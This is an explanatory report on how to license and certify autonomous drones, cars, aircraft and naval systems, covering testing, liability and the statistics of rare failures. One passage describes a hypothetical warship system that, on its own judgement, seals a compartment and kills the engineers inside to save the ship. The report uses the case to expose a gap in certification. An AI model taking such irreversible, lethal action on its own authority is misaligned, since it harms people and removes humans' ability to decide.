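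A restricted licence lets a drone do useful work before it can handle all the conditions it is meant for. Tate and colleagues suggest that a drone intended for all weathers might start with daytime photography in fair weather and light wind, while its operators collect data to support a wider licence. Those flights could reveal faults in navigation or image processing, but they would provide little evidence about how the drone performs in strong wind.

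Many places restrict new drivers to easier conditions, partly so that they can gain experience before facing harder ones. Fortune (2015) reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued that driving in good conditions won't make an automated system better in rough ones. Improvement would have to come from a software update, although machine learning could change this. For most machines, then, a restricted stage limits the harm they can do while developers collect data. Any improvement arrives in a new version, which needs its own examination.

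Either the drone or a person also has to notice when the drone leaves its licensed conditions. A person with a restricted licence can look at the sky and decide not to fly. London and Danks point out in *Regulating Autonomous Systems* that autonomous vehicles take over the job of recognising their situation. A licence for light wind therefore protects people only if the drone can measure the wind reliably or a person checks it before and during the flight.

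*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) develops a similar idea. The authority would keep a list of permitted pairs of uses and contexts and revise it step by step, much as drug regulators require trials in stages. The list could become very long, because five conditions with three bands each, such as light, moderate and strong wind, produce 243 combinations for a single use. Tate and colleagues hoped that evidence about parts of a system could be combined to support a licence for the whole, but in 2016 they found few concrete methods for doing this.

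### Adapting the examinations

Developers can draw requirements from human licences, but supporters of licensing also want the machine to take a test. According to the University of Michigan's *Driver’s licenses for self-driving cars?*, Sivak and Schoettle noted that most driving tests assess vision, knowledge of the rules and physical control of the car. They argued that self-driving cars need testing because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so the cars will differ in how well they drive.

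Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former United States Navy fighter pilot, has argued for adapting the vision test in particular. *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018), a blog post about one of her interviews, explains that driverless cars combine data from several kinds of sensor, and that California did not test the combined result as it tests drivers' eyesight. Reading letters from a chart is enough for a person because examiners can assume that someone who sees a cyclist clearly will recognise one. A car's camera could be sharper than any human eye, but its software could still mistake the cyclist for a road sign. An equivalent test for cars would have to check what the whole system recognises, at different distances and in rain, darkness and low sun.

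In a briefing for congressional staff reported by Duke Today (2018), Cummings also said that driverless cars lacked the flexibility people can provide in dangerous situations. An examiner would not discover this by giving the car the standard road test for human drivers.

In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety*, Mark Roboff, then chairman of SAE's committee on AI in aviation, compared certifying a neural network with examining a pilot. Examiners rely on ground school and a check flight. They do not study the pilot's neurons, and would not understand the readings if they did. Roboff compared ground school to the training data, which must represent the real world, and the check flight to the simulators and tests that measure the network's performance.

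His comparison explains how an authority could approve a network that nobody can interpret, but it does not by itself lead to licensing. Roboff's committee later drafted ARP6983, which applies learning assurance to a component before it enters service and does not include the gradually widening permission that IDA proposed.

Practical examinations for vehicles are further along. In The Hill, researchers at Mcity, a University of Michigan partnership with government and industry, describe a two-part assessment. A licensing test checks basic road competence with about 50 tests covering hundreds of scenarios, and a "Driving Intelligence Test" focuses on dangerous situations. Mcity's director, Henry Liu, told the Associated Press that a company ready to deploy many vehicles should find a basic test easy, but acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash (Fortune (2024)).

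In June 2026 German inspectors tried out a road test for self-driving cars in Berlin traffic. EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich, drove a city route three times while three independent teams from TÜV, the German inspection bodies, assessed the method. Komarov (2026) explains in *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam* that the purpose was to test the examination, not to approve the vehicle. Such a trial is necessary because a road test is of little use if examiners reach different verdicts on the same drive. TÜV's president told All About Industries that such drives can assess how reliably a vehicle detects its surroundings, interprets traffic and responds to conditions.

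### Public trust

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026) that familiar licensing routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. This is plausible because most adults have taken a driving test or know someone who has, so they have a rough idea of what a pass means. Very few could judge whether a developer had met 62 or 69 software objectives.

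Hyundai has already used a driving test this way, having an examiner certified by Nevada's motor vehicle department assess its self-driving Ioniq 5 in Las Vegas. Carscoops reports that she passes only 16% of the people she tests. It also reports a survey in which just 9% of Americans said they trusted robotaxis. A pass from such a strict examiner makes good publicity, but she developed her standards by watching people's mistakes. If the test misses the mistakes that machines make, it may persuade the public to trust an unsafe car.

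### Supervised practice in medicine

An example from medicine shows another way to stage permission. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and the regulator loosens supervision as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What the physician does | When the physician can catch an error |
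|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Possibly after treatment has begun |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Only if the sample includes it |

This resembles the training of a junior doctor, whose supervisor checks everything at first and less as confidence grows. It also has most elements of IDA's scheme: the list of treatments limits the mission, the physician serves as the oracle, and testing continues in service through the weekly sample. But IDA's drone gains permission to do harder things, whereas the prescribing system would keep doing the same thing with less supervision.

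The last stage provides much weaker protection than the first. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, four of them are wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one wrong prescription, so on average it would take more than five weeks to find the first error. This may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but it would not be for drugs with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one.

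The number of patients a system has handled is also a poor reason to loosen supervision unless the results are good. Reviewing five hundred cases can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones, and even common mistakes will keep the system from advancing only if somebody has decided in advance how many are too many.

### Why a pass may mean less for a machine

A driving examiner might watch a candidate for 40 minutes and see no fires, floods or children running into the road. The examiner can still infer a good deal about how the candidate would respond to them, because the candidate has lived among people and solid objects for at least 16 years, wants to stay alive, and is similar to millions of drivers whose records are known. The road test checks the few skills that vary among such people. The minimum age is also evidence, since it stands in for maturity, which no examiner measures. Professional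 licences also depend on more than an exam. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, the final licensing decision requires verifying all the credentials a job demands, which can include completed training.

A machine takes the same test without any of this background. Its developers may have tuned it, deliberately or not, to the kinds of scenario that examiners use. A car could then stop for every test dummy and fail to stop for a person in a wheelchair. A machine's good performance on 20 manoeuvres may be evidence only that it can do those 20, whereas a human candidate's is evidence of a general ability that will also help with the 21st.

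Machines also fail in ways that examiners would not think to test. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) recounts that the robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was pinned underneath, so the car began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Nearly all human drivers would realise that someone they had just run over might be under the car, and no driving test checks for this.

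A human licence covers one person, but a machine's licence would cover every copy of the software. A misconception that makes one new driver in 1,000 dangerous would, in a software version, make every car running it dangerous in the same situation. The cars can also fail at the same moment. Cummings told Physics Today that Waymo's cars stopped and gridlocked San Francisco during a power outage because they were waiting to hear from their remote operators.

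Some supporters of testing accept much of this. Srikanth Saripalli, who develops autonomous shuttles, argued in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that machines should face stricter tests than people, because examiners cannot assume that a machine has instincts or a sense of self-preservation. Huan Xu, an aerospace engineer, went further in a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university. Her group's software for landing helicopters performed adequately in real-world tests, but she said it could not replace human judgement in abnormal conditions. She concluded that certification must cover such conditions and needs an objective definition of them.

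### The FAA's objection to personification

The FAA objects to comparing the machine to a human operator. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* tells the industry to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human.

When automation takes over a person's task, responsibility for performing it safely shifts from the operator to the system's designer. Calling the automation a copilot suggests that it can carry some of that responsibility. The FAA holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and that its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns the responsibility elsewhere.

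The other reason is that pilots need an accurate idea of how their equipment works. A pilot who thinks of the automation as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, perhaps by hesitating, sounding unsure or asking for help. But a neural network can give a badly wrong answer as quickly and steadily as a right one. The FAA adds that pilots cannot reason or negotiate with a system containing AI the way they can with another person.

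Calling an approval a "licence" could encourage both mistakes. People who hear that a car has passed its driving test may assume that it has a driver's common sense, which the test did not establish. The familiarity that Pfotenhauer and colleagues see as an advantage could therefore mislead the public.

The FAA's objection is weaker against IDA's proposal, which does not require anyone to treat the machine as a person. An authority could issue the licence to the manufacturer for a particular software version and hold the manufacturer responsible for staying within the licence's limits. The objection would then apply more to the name and the publicity than to the method.

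### Randomised and much larger tests

Examiners can make memorising useless by generating new scenarios for each test. Suppose a car handles 90% of the situations within its licence and must pass all 50 scenarios in a test. If examiners publish the scenarios, developers can adjust the car until it passes every one, but if examiners draw them at random from the whole range of those situations, the car's chance of passing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200.

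The same calculation shows why a machine's test should be much longer than a person's:

| Share of situations handled correctly | Chance of passing 50 random scenarios | Chance of passing 1,000 | Chance of passing 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 99% | 61% | 0.004% | Almost none |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% | Almost none |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% | 0.005% |

A car that mishandles one situation in 100 would probably pass the 50-scenario test but almost certainly fail the 1,000-scenario one. If each scenario lasts two minutes, 100,000 of them would take a human candidate more than 3,300 hours, or about 83 working weeks. A thousand copies of the software running in simulators could finish them in less than four hours. Simulators can also include situations too dangerous to stage with people, such as a child running out from behind a van.

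In IDA's companion volume on technical methods, Tate and colleagues describe this use of simulation. They treat each run as a trial that succeeds or fails, then estimate the probability of success from many runs. Estimating how often rare failures occur takes an enormous number of runs, but testers can reduce that number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality and correcting for this in the calculation.

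These tests still cover only what the scenario generator can produce. If its programmers never thought of a pedestrian trapped under the car, none of its scenarios will include one, whether it generates 100,000 or a million. The simulator may also differ from reality in ways that affect a neural network, for example by rendering rain too neatly. Randomised tests therefore address the objection that the machine could memorise individual scenarios, but not the objection that the machine and its examiners may have overlooked the same situations.

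### Checking how the machine reached its answer

IDA's own reply is to test the reasons for a system's behaviour as well as the behaviour. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. It might have failed to detect the tree, failed to recognise it as a tree, lacked the information that trees are impassable, planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. These causes look the same from outside but need different remedies, and the last may need none. Tate wants instruments that can tell them apart. He argues that a certifying body can be more confident about untested situations if a system consistently acts for the right reasons.

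This is close to the opposite of Roboff's view that examiners need not look inside the machine. Examiners don't need to inspect a pilot's neurons because they already know a great deal about how people think and can ask the pilot to explain a decision. They have no such knowledge of a new machine, so they have more reason to inspect its workings. Inspection is practical when separate modules detect objects, identify them and plan a path, since testers can record each module's output, but it is much harder when one network does all three.

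Software has a clear advantage over people in correcting mistakes. Every new driver has to learn from experience, and many repeat mistakes that others have made. Rivera and Dietrich point out that once developers correct an error in automated flying software, the software will not repeat it. The correction can reach every copy through the same shared software that spreads a fault. The two also say that aviation can benefit only if authorities find an efficient way to certify updates, a process that can currently take years and cost millions of dollars.

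Corrections also depend on the company reporting what went wrong. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise submitted a report that left out the dragging. In Bauranov's account, the consequences were that Cruise lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned and General Motors eventually shut it down. An authority that widens or withdraws a machine's licence based on its record has to rely on the organisation that keeps the record, and no examination of the car would have shown whether Cruise could be trusted to keep it.

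## The case for approving equipment, operators and organisations together

The fourth position is that an authority should approve the equipment, the people who work with it and the organisation that runs it as one arrangement. No single part then has to ensure safety alone, but the applicant must show that each part can do its share and that the shares together cover every hazard.

Aviation authorities already approve aircraft, pilots and airlines, but separately. This works as long as everyone knows where one approval stops and the next begins. When software takes over some of the pilot's decisions, responsibility for those decisions shifts to the manufacturer, but the aircraft's approval may not include the evidence about them.

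### The Royal Navy's two findings, and a third

The Royal Navy divides safety in a similar way. Equipment is "safe to operate" once engineers have defended its safety case and obtained a certificate from the Naval Authority, which sets the maritime rules. Crews "operate safely" when training authorities have trained them and their commanding officer makes sure they follow that training. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compare the first standard to a British car's MOT certificate and the second to the driver's licence.

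A named person, the duty holder, accepts any remaining risk to life. More severe risks require a more senior duty holder, so a commanding officer can accept minor risks but must refer major ones upwards. The Ministry of Defence set up this system after a 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft and all 14 people on board.

Spayne and colleagues argue that neither finding covers a machine that makes its own decisions. They imagine software that manages a warship's machinery and detects a fire near a leaking fuel valve. It calculates that the engineers in the compartment can neither put out the fire nor escape before the flames reach the fuel. It seals the compartment and removes the oxygen, which saves the ship and kills the engineers. A human chief engineer might have done the same, and a court could have asked why. But the usual software certification process does not assess judgements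 of this kind, and training authorities, who know how to train people, do not know how to validate a network's training data.

They therefore propose a third finding, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". The other two findings would remain, since the ship still contains ordinary hardware and its crew still need training for emergencies. The Navy would map everything the system interacts with, assess the risks, and decide whether to continue, based partly on whether the job needs autonomy at all. A system that passed would get interim accreditation for a particular environment. Full accreditation would follow only after consistently safe service, and the Navy could withdraw it at any time.

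The proposal identifies a real gap, but parts of it would be hard to carry out. It calls for assuring individual computations where practicable, although Spayne and colleagues note that a complex system may contain billions of them. The model was still hypothetical when they presented it in 2024, and they were checking it through interviews. They also concluded that assurance would cost too much for the Navy to buy autonomous systems routinely.

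Their interviews provide a practical reason for keeping human operators. Developers of autonomous ships and cars had often left out manual controls, assuming that nobody would need them, and then had to add them back or abandon their trials. Interviewees wanted autonomy to be adjustable, like the volume on a radio. That would make a ship more useful but harder to approve, because each setting divides the work differently and the crew have to manage the changes between settings.

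### Allocating the hazards

Pilots normally hold authority, responsibility and accountability together, but automation can separate them. Blanks and colleagues define authority as the power to make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry out a task, and accountability as the duty to answer for what happened. In their view, automation can have authority and responsibility, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable.

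Blanks and colleagues would leave accountability with the operating organisation. An airline that sends an aircraft to an outside repair shop is still accountable for the work, and they apply the same reasoning to decisions that an airline delegates to software. The comparison is imperfect because an airline can audit a repair shop against written procedures but cannot do the same with a neural network. They therefore want manufacturers to define the automation's limits, make its decisions reasonably transparent and let the operating organisation configure it to follow approved procedures.

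With these roles settled, the applicant can go through the hazards one at a time. Whoever or whatever takes on a hazard needs enough information to notice it, enough time to respond and the means to do so. If a collision is one second away and a remote assistant needs two seconds to understand the camera picture, no amount of training will help, so the vehicle has to deal with that hazard itself. Part of an allocation for a driverless taxi service might look like this:

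| Hazard | Allocated to | Evidence required | Assumption about another part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | Equipment | Safety case and braking tests | The organisation keeps the sensors clean |
| The taxi stops in the path of an ambulance | Remote assistant | Training records and timed exercises | The taxi reports the problem and the data link works |
| The brake pads wear out | Organisation | Inspection and repair records | The manufacturer's inspection interval suits city driving |
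| A passenger collapses | Remote assistant | Emergency drills | A camera or button alerts the assistant |

The last column shows where evidence about one part depends on an assumption about another. These dependencies need their own tests, because every part can meet its requirements while the combination fails.

Suppose the manufacturer expects each taxi to stop in a dangerous place once in 1,000 hours, and assumes that remote assistants will resolve 99% of these stops in time. Its safety case reports one unresolved stop in 100,000 hours, and the operating organisation plans its staffing around this figure. With 100 taxis running ten hours a day, it prepares for one dangerous stop every 100 days but gets one every day. The manufacturer's 99% assumption was realistic only for a team that expected daily calls.

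Planning for average demand can cause a similar failure. Suppose each taxi also needs routine advice every four hours, and each request takes three minutes. A hundred taxis make 25 requests an hour, enough to keep 1.25 assistants busy on average. If three assistants are on duty and requests arrive at random, about 16% of requests wait, and those wait less than two minutes on average. But if a power cut disables the traffic lights and all 100 taxis request help at once, the last one waits 99 minutes. Waymo's cars had much the same problem in San Francisco. The operating organisation could find this weakness by rehearsing a power cut with its real staff and software. It could then hire more assistants, run fewer taxis or ask the developer to make the software handle dead traffic lights without advice.

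### People and software as a crew

The interaction between a person and the software is harder to test, because the person may misunderstand what the software is doing and the software may have wrong information about the person. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, written for NASA in a project called ARIAS, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) examined this interaction in airliners where software would reduce or replace the work of one of the two pilots.

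Existing safety arguments often end with the automation handing control to a pilot. With fewer pilots, the automation has to resolve more problems itself. The ARIAS team, from Honeywell and SRI International, derived requirements from crew resource management. The requirements cover monitoring instruments, working through checklists and communicating with the remaining pilot and air traffic control, as well as flying the aircraft.

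The team used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards in these interactions. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. They then ask how each command could cause harm, for example by being missing, wrong, too late or too long. The team applied the method to lowering the landing gear. In a shared cockpit, it could reveal that the gear might stay up because the pilot expects the software to lower it, while the software will not do so without the pilot's command. Nothing has broken, so an analysis based only on component failure rates would miss this hazard.

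In *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report for the Computing Community Consortium (a US research body), Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude that operators would still need some kind of licence even if the autonomy were assured. They point out that automation can cause mistakes by giving its supervisor late, wrong or insufficient feedback. An operator therefore has to know the limits of the particular system as well as the task, as pilots already do when they qualify to fly a particular type of aircraft.

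Blanks and colleagues identify another connection, between the operating organisation's procedures and the manufacturer's software. An airline that discovers a safety problem can rewrite a procedure and brief its pilots, but if the procedure is part of the software, the airline has to ask the manufacturer for an update and wait for it.

### Great Britain's driverless pilot scheme

Companies in Great Britain can now apply for a combined approval. The Department for Transport's guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (31 March 2026), explains how they can run vehicles on public roads without a safety driver. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*, officials assess the vehicle, its driving system, its operation and any passenger service.

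The company begins with ordinary vehicle approval. The technical rules are still written for vehicles with a driver, so a vehicle without a driver's seat or manual controls is unlikely to pass.

The company then applies for a vehicle special order, which exempts the vehicle from rules it cannot meet. One such rule is expected to be a 1986 regulation against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. To get the exemption, the company has to satisfy most of the scheme's safety requirements, which cover the vehicle, the safety case, the safety management system and the operating organisation.

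The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must perform the whole driving task without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Assessors audit the company's processes, examine its safety case and then run spot tests on roads and tracks and in simulation.

This requirement limits the combined approach. A company cannot compensate for weak driving software by paying somebody to watch it, because the scheme excludes any vehicle that needs a person ready to intervene immediately. The equipment must therefore handle all the moment-to-moment driving, while the staff and the organisation deal with other hazards, such as breakdowns, passengers in difficulty, poor maintenance and cyberattacks.

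Officials review the operating organisation's documents and then visit to see whether its staff follow them. The organisation has to detect and respond to problems during journeys, maintain the vehicles and software, and hold adequate insurance. Its incident plan must explain how firefighters can enter a vehicle, free trapped passengers and prevent the vehicle from moving.

Remote staff may advise the driving system without driving the vehicle themselves. If a fallen tree blocks the road, for instance, an assistant might suggest a way round it. The company has to show that its data links are fast and reliable enough, and that it has a plan for when they fail. Safety also depends on how the vehicle responds to bad advice. If an assistant suggests using the opposite lane while a lorry is approaching, the vehicle should refuse. If it goes ahead, the advice was in effect a command, and the assistant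 was driving without a proper view of the road. Testers could check whether the vehicle refuses bad advice by giving it some on purpose.

Under the scheme, the company assesses the risks of each remote role and provides evidence about training, working hours and background checks. The scheme does not create a licence for remote staff. A UK-registered doctor should assess anyone whose role depends on good health. Minimum age and driving licence requirements vary by role, and the Department for Transport may ask for more when someone can strongly influence how a vehicle drives. This flexibility is useful while companies are still working out what the job involves. But remote assistants have to satisfy an employer whose arrangements officials have reviewed, rather than an examiner, as pilots do. This is weaker than the individual licensing that Topcu and colleagues expect operators to need.

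A company that wants to carry passengers in a taxi-like or bus-like service also needs a permit, available since May 2026. The company must show good repute, sound finances, operational competence and a plan for keeping passengers safe. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, reports that permits in the pilot phase should last at most 12 to 18 months. The local licensing authority must also consent to taxi-like services, a decision that involves questions no vehicle test covers. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses congestion, accessibility, passenger safeguarding and emergency services among the criteria for consent.

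Once vehicles are running, the company has to report collisions and other safety incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. It must report a cyberattack within 72 hours. It must also notify the Vehicle Certification Agency of certain hardware and software changes before making them. If the company breaks these conditions, it can lose the special order.

London's first robotaxi service launched under ordinary private-hire licensing rather than this scheme. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September. A licensed driver sits in every car, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. At that time, no company had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process in London. The cars still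 carried drivers in November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The scheme therefore shows in detail how to assemble a combined approval, but there is not yet any evidence from London of how well it works.

### The United Nations and European Union rules

British assessors rely heavily on a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving. They use it to judge the driving system, the safety case and the safety management system, and to decide which incidents companies must report. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* says such rules are valuable because they give countries a common legal and technical framework. The scheme relies mainly on British guidance and industry standards for the operating organisation and its remote staff. The UN regulation was not in force when the scheme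 began, and Jones Day still described it as a draft in June 2026.

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act puts more emphasis on the person. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against over-reliance, and being able to override or stop them. British law takes almost the opposite approach to driverless vehicles, since it counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when writing separate AI rules for those products, as EASA is doing for aviation. For the high-risk systems that Article 14 covers directly, the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

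### Who answers when nobody is driving

Topcu and colleagues ask who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm, especially if nobody can tell whether the fault lay with a person, the system or both. Blanks and colleagues favour holding the operating organisation responsible, while the FAA's AI roadmap favours holding the designer and maintainer responsible. There is a case for each, because the organisation chose to run the service and the designer determined how the software would behave. Unless the law settles the question, the organisation and the designer can blame each other.

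The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) will make both developers and operating organisations answerable in Britain when the rest of it comes into force, which the government expects from late 2027. Each vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its developer, that is generally responsible for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. On journeys with nobody in charge of the vehicle, a licensed operating organisation will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can fine the developer or order it to prevent similar violations. The developer is exempt only if the operating organisation's breach of its own duties was the whole cause, and if both contributed, the government can act against both.

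Injured people can be compensated before this argument is settled. Under a 2018 law that already applies to the pilot scheme, the insurer pays for harm that a listed vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2024 Act also covers cars in which a person sits ready to take over when asked. While the system is driving, that person is generally not liable for how the car drives. If the car asks the person to take control, liability returns at the end of a set period. The person must be able to perceive the request and have enough time to respond. The car must drive safely in the meantime and deal safely with a failure to respond. If it does not deal safely with that failure and an offence results, the person remains immune. The UK Parliament has written assumptions about this handover into law, although whether people can take over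 in time is a separate question. The driver of a Wayve car in London sits in the same seat and watches similar software but has no such immunity.

A driverless vehicle also has no driver to prosecute for bad driving. In Britain, a person who kills someone by driving carelessly can go to prison. If a driverless vehicle makes the same mistake, the insurer pays and the developer may face a fine or lose its authorisation. Prosecutors could still use general laws such as corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in how the company was managed. Spayne and colleagues cite the lack of human-like accountability as one reason autonomous weapons and ships may struggle to reach an acceptable level of risk.

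Supporters of the British approach can reply that punishing one driver does little to change how others drive, whereas an order to a developer can correct a whole fleet. This is a persuasive argument about preventing future deaths, but it is less satisfying to a bereaved family that wants someone held responsible. Fines may also lose their effect if governments protect companies too generously. Topcu and colleagues warn that liability waivers could lead companies to focus on meeting the wording of a standard instead of building safe vehicles.

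### Whether a named person becomes a formality

The British Act is meant to stop companies from meeting demands for accountability by merely putting somebody's name on a form. The government can require a company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information the company must provide. If the company gives false safety information or withholds what it must report, the nominated person also commits an offence unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers who agreed to the deception are guilty too.

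The offence carries up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. Parliament passed these provisions after Cruise left the dragging out of its report on the San Francisco crash, and a similar omission could lead to prosecution under them.

However, the nominated person is responsible for the information, not for the vehicle's safety. Someone who accurately reports that a vehicle is dangerous has met the obligation, even if the company keeps operating it until the government intervenes.

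As a fleet grows, the role can also become nominal, with the person signing for a process that other people carry out. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each run ten hours a day and have one reportable incident per 1,000 hours. One person can properly read the resulting ten reports a day. With 10,000 vehicles there would be 100 reports a day, which would take 25 hours to read at 15 minutes each.

The pilot scheme has a similar role, in which a single responsible person signs the data that a passenger service discloses. This person should be senior and have the skills, resources and authority for the job. But the company may use an outside contractor who meets the same requirements, and a contractor may find it harder to challenge the managers who pay them. The 2024 Act's penalties for false safety information are not due to apply until the rest of the Act does.

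In aviation, the pilot in command could also become a formality if one pilot commanded several flights. Blanks and colleagues ask how this could work, distinguishing control (operating the aircraft) from command (having the final say). They also ask whether configuring the automation beforehand would count as command. Suppose that each flight needs its commander's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. When two or more flights need it at once, at least one would have a commander in name only. This would happen about 0.7% of the time with three flights and about 9% of the time with ten. A storm affecting all ten would make it much more likely.

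An authority can limit how much depends on one person's honesty or attention. It could cap the number of flights per pilot, based on measurements of how often flights need a pilot's help. The UK Parliament gave the government powers to demand documents, interview staff and search premises with a warrant. Ministers can require police forces and road authorities to report incidents, which would make it riskier for a company to hide a crash.

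The Royal Navy's duty holders are a better model for the named person, because they decide whether to accept a risk and can refuse. The Nimrod inquiry found that preparing the aircraft's safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise. Someone who must personally accept the risk and can stop the operation has a strong reason to question such a document. Authorities could require a driverless taxi company to give its named person the same power, and then ask when that person last used it. If the company had reported hundreds of incidents and the named person had never restricted the service, they would have good reason to investigate whether the power was real.

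## Can testing and experience show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

All four positions rely at some point on a record of safe operation. How much a clean record proves depends mainly on its length, and nobody can wait long enough to collect the record needed for the rarest failures.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that a system has a constant average failure rate λ, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. Its chance of running for a time T without failing is e^(−λT). Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit need a run so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it. For any level of confidence C:

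e^(−λT) = 1 − C

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so T is about 3/λ. The run must be long enough that a system with failure rate λ, the highest allowed, would fail about three times on average.

| What the record should support | Limit | Record needed without a failure | What that would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic failure condition on an airliner is rare enough | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | One aircraft flying non-stop for about 340,000 years |
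| A driverless car kills no more often than American drivers do | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph for 12.5 years |
| A prescribing system seldom makes a serious error | 0.6% of prescriptions | 500 prescriptions | A physician's review of every one |

In the first case, even 10,000 airliners carrying the same equipment, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to collect enough evidence. In the medical example, 500 correct prescriptions take little time to collect, but they cannot rule out one serious error in every 167 prescriptions. At 400 prescriptions a week, that rate would mean more than two serious errors a week. To lower the limit on the error rate to one in 10,000, the physician would have to review 30,000 prescriptions and find nothing seriously wrong.

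These records are the shortest possible because they contain no failures. After one failure, testers need 4.7/λ instead of 3/λ. After two, they need 6.3/λ, or about 580 million miles for the driverless car. A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with half the allowed failure rate would complete 3/λ without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate would do so 74% of the time.

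### Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to avoid the long tests this arithmetic requires. Working at NASA's Langley Research Center, they found none that worked. They modelled a program that receives a stream of inputs and has the same small chance of failing on each. If its probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹, its mean time to failure must be at least about ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. They added that if the chance of failure varied during a flight, testing would take even longer, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage.

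Engineers normally fix a program when it fails, but even with these fixes, testing could take far too long to reach the aviation target. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these results and extended it. At ten inputs a second, the program would reach the aviation target after testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

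Redundancy doesn't remove the need for impractically long tests. If separate teams write two versions of a program, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, provided their failures are independent. But somebody has to show that they are independent. Testers would have to run the two versions for billions of hours to establish that they fail together less than once in a billion hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson also found evidence against independence when they tested 27 separately written versions of one program a million times. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

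Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why debugging has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. After 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

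They also calculated what an assessor with no prior opinion of a program can conclude from a record without failures. If the program has run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). The chance that it will last as long again is therefore only one half. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of a further billion is about one in a million.

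Unlike Butler and Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. An aircraft program with a clean record over land would therefore need some new evidence of reliability over the sea if its inputs there were different.

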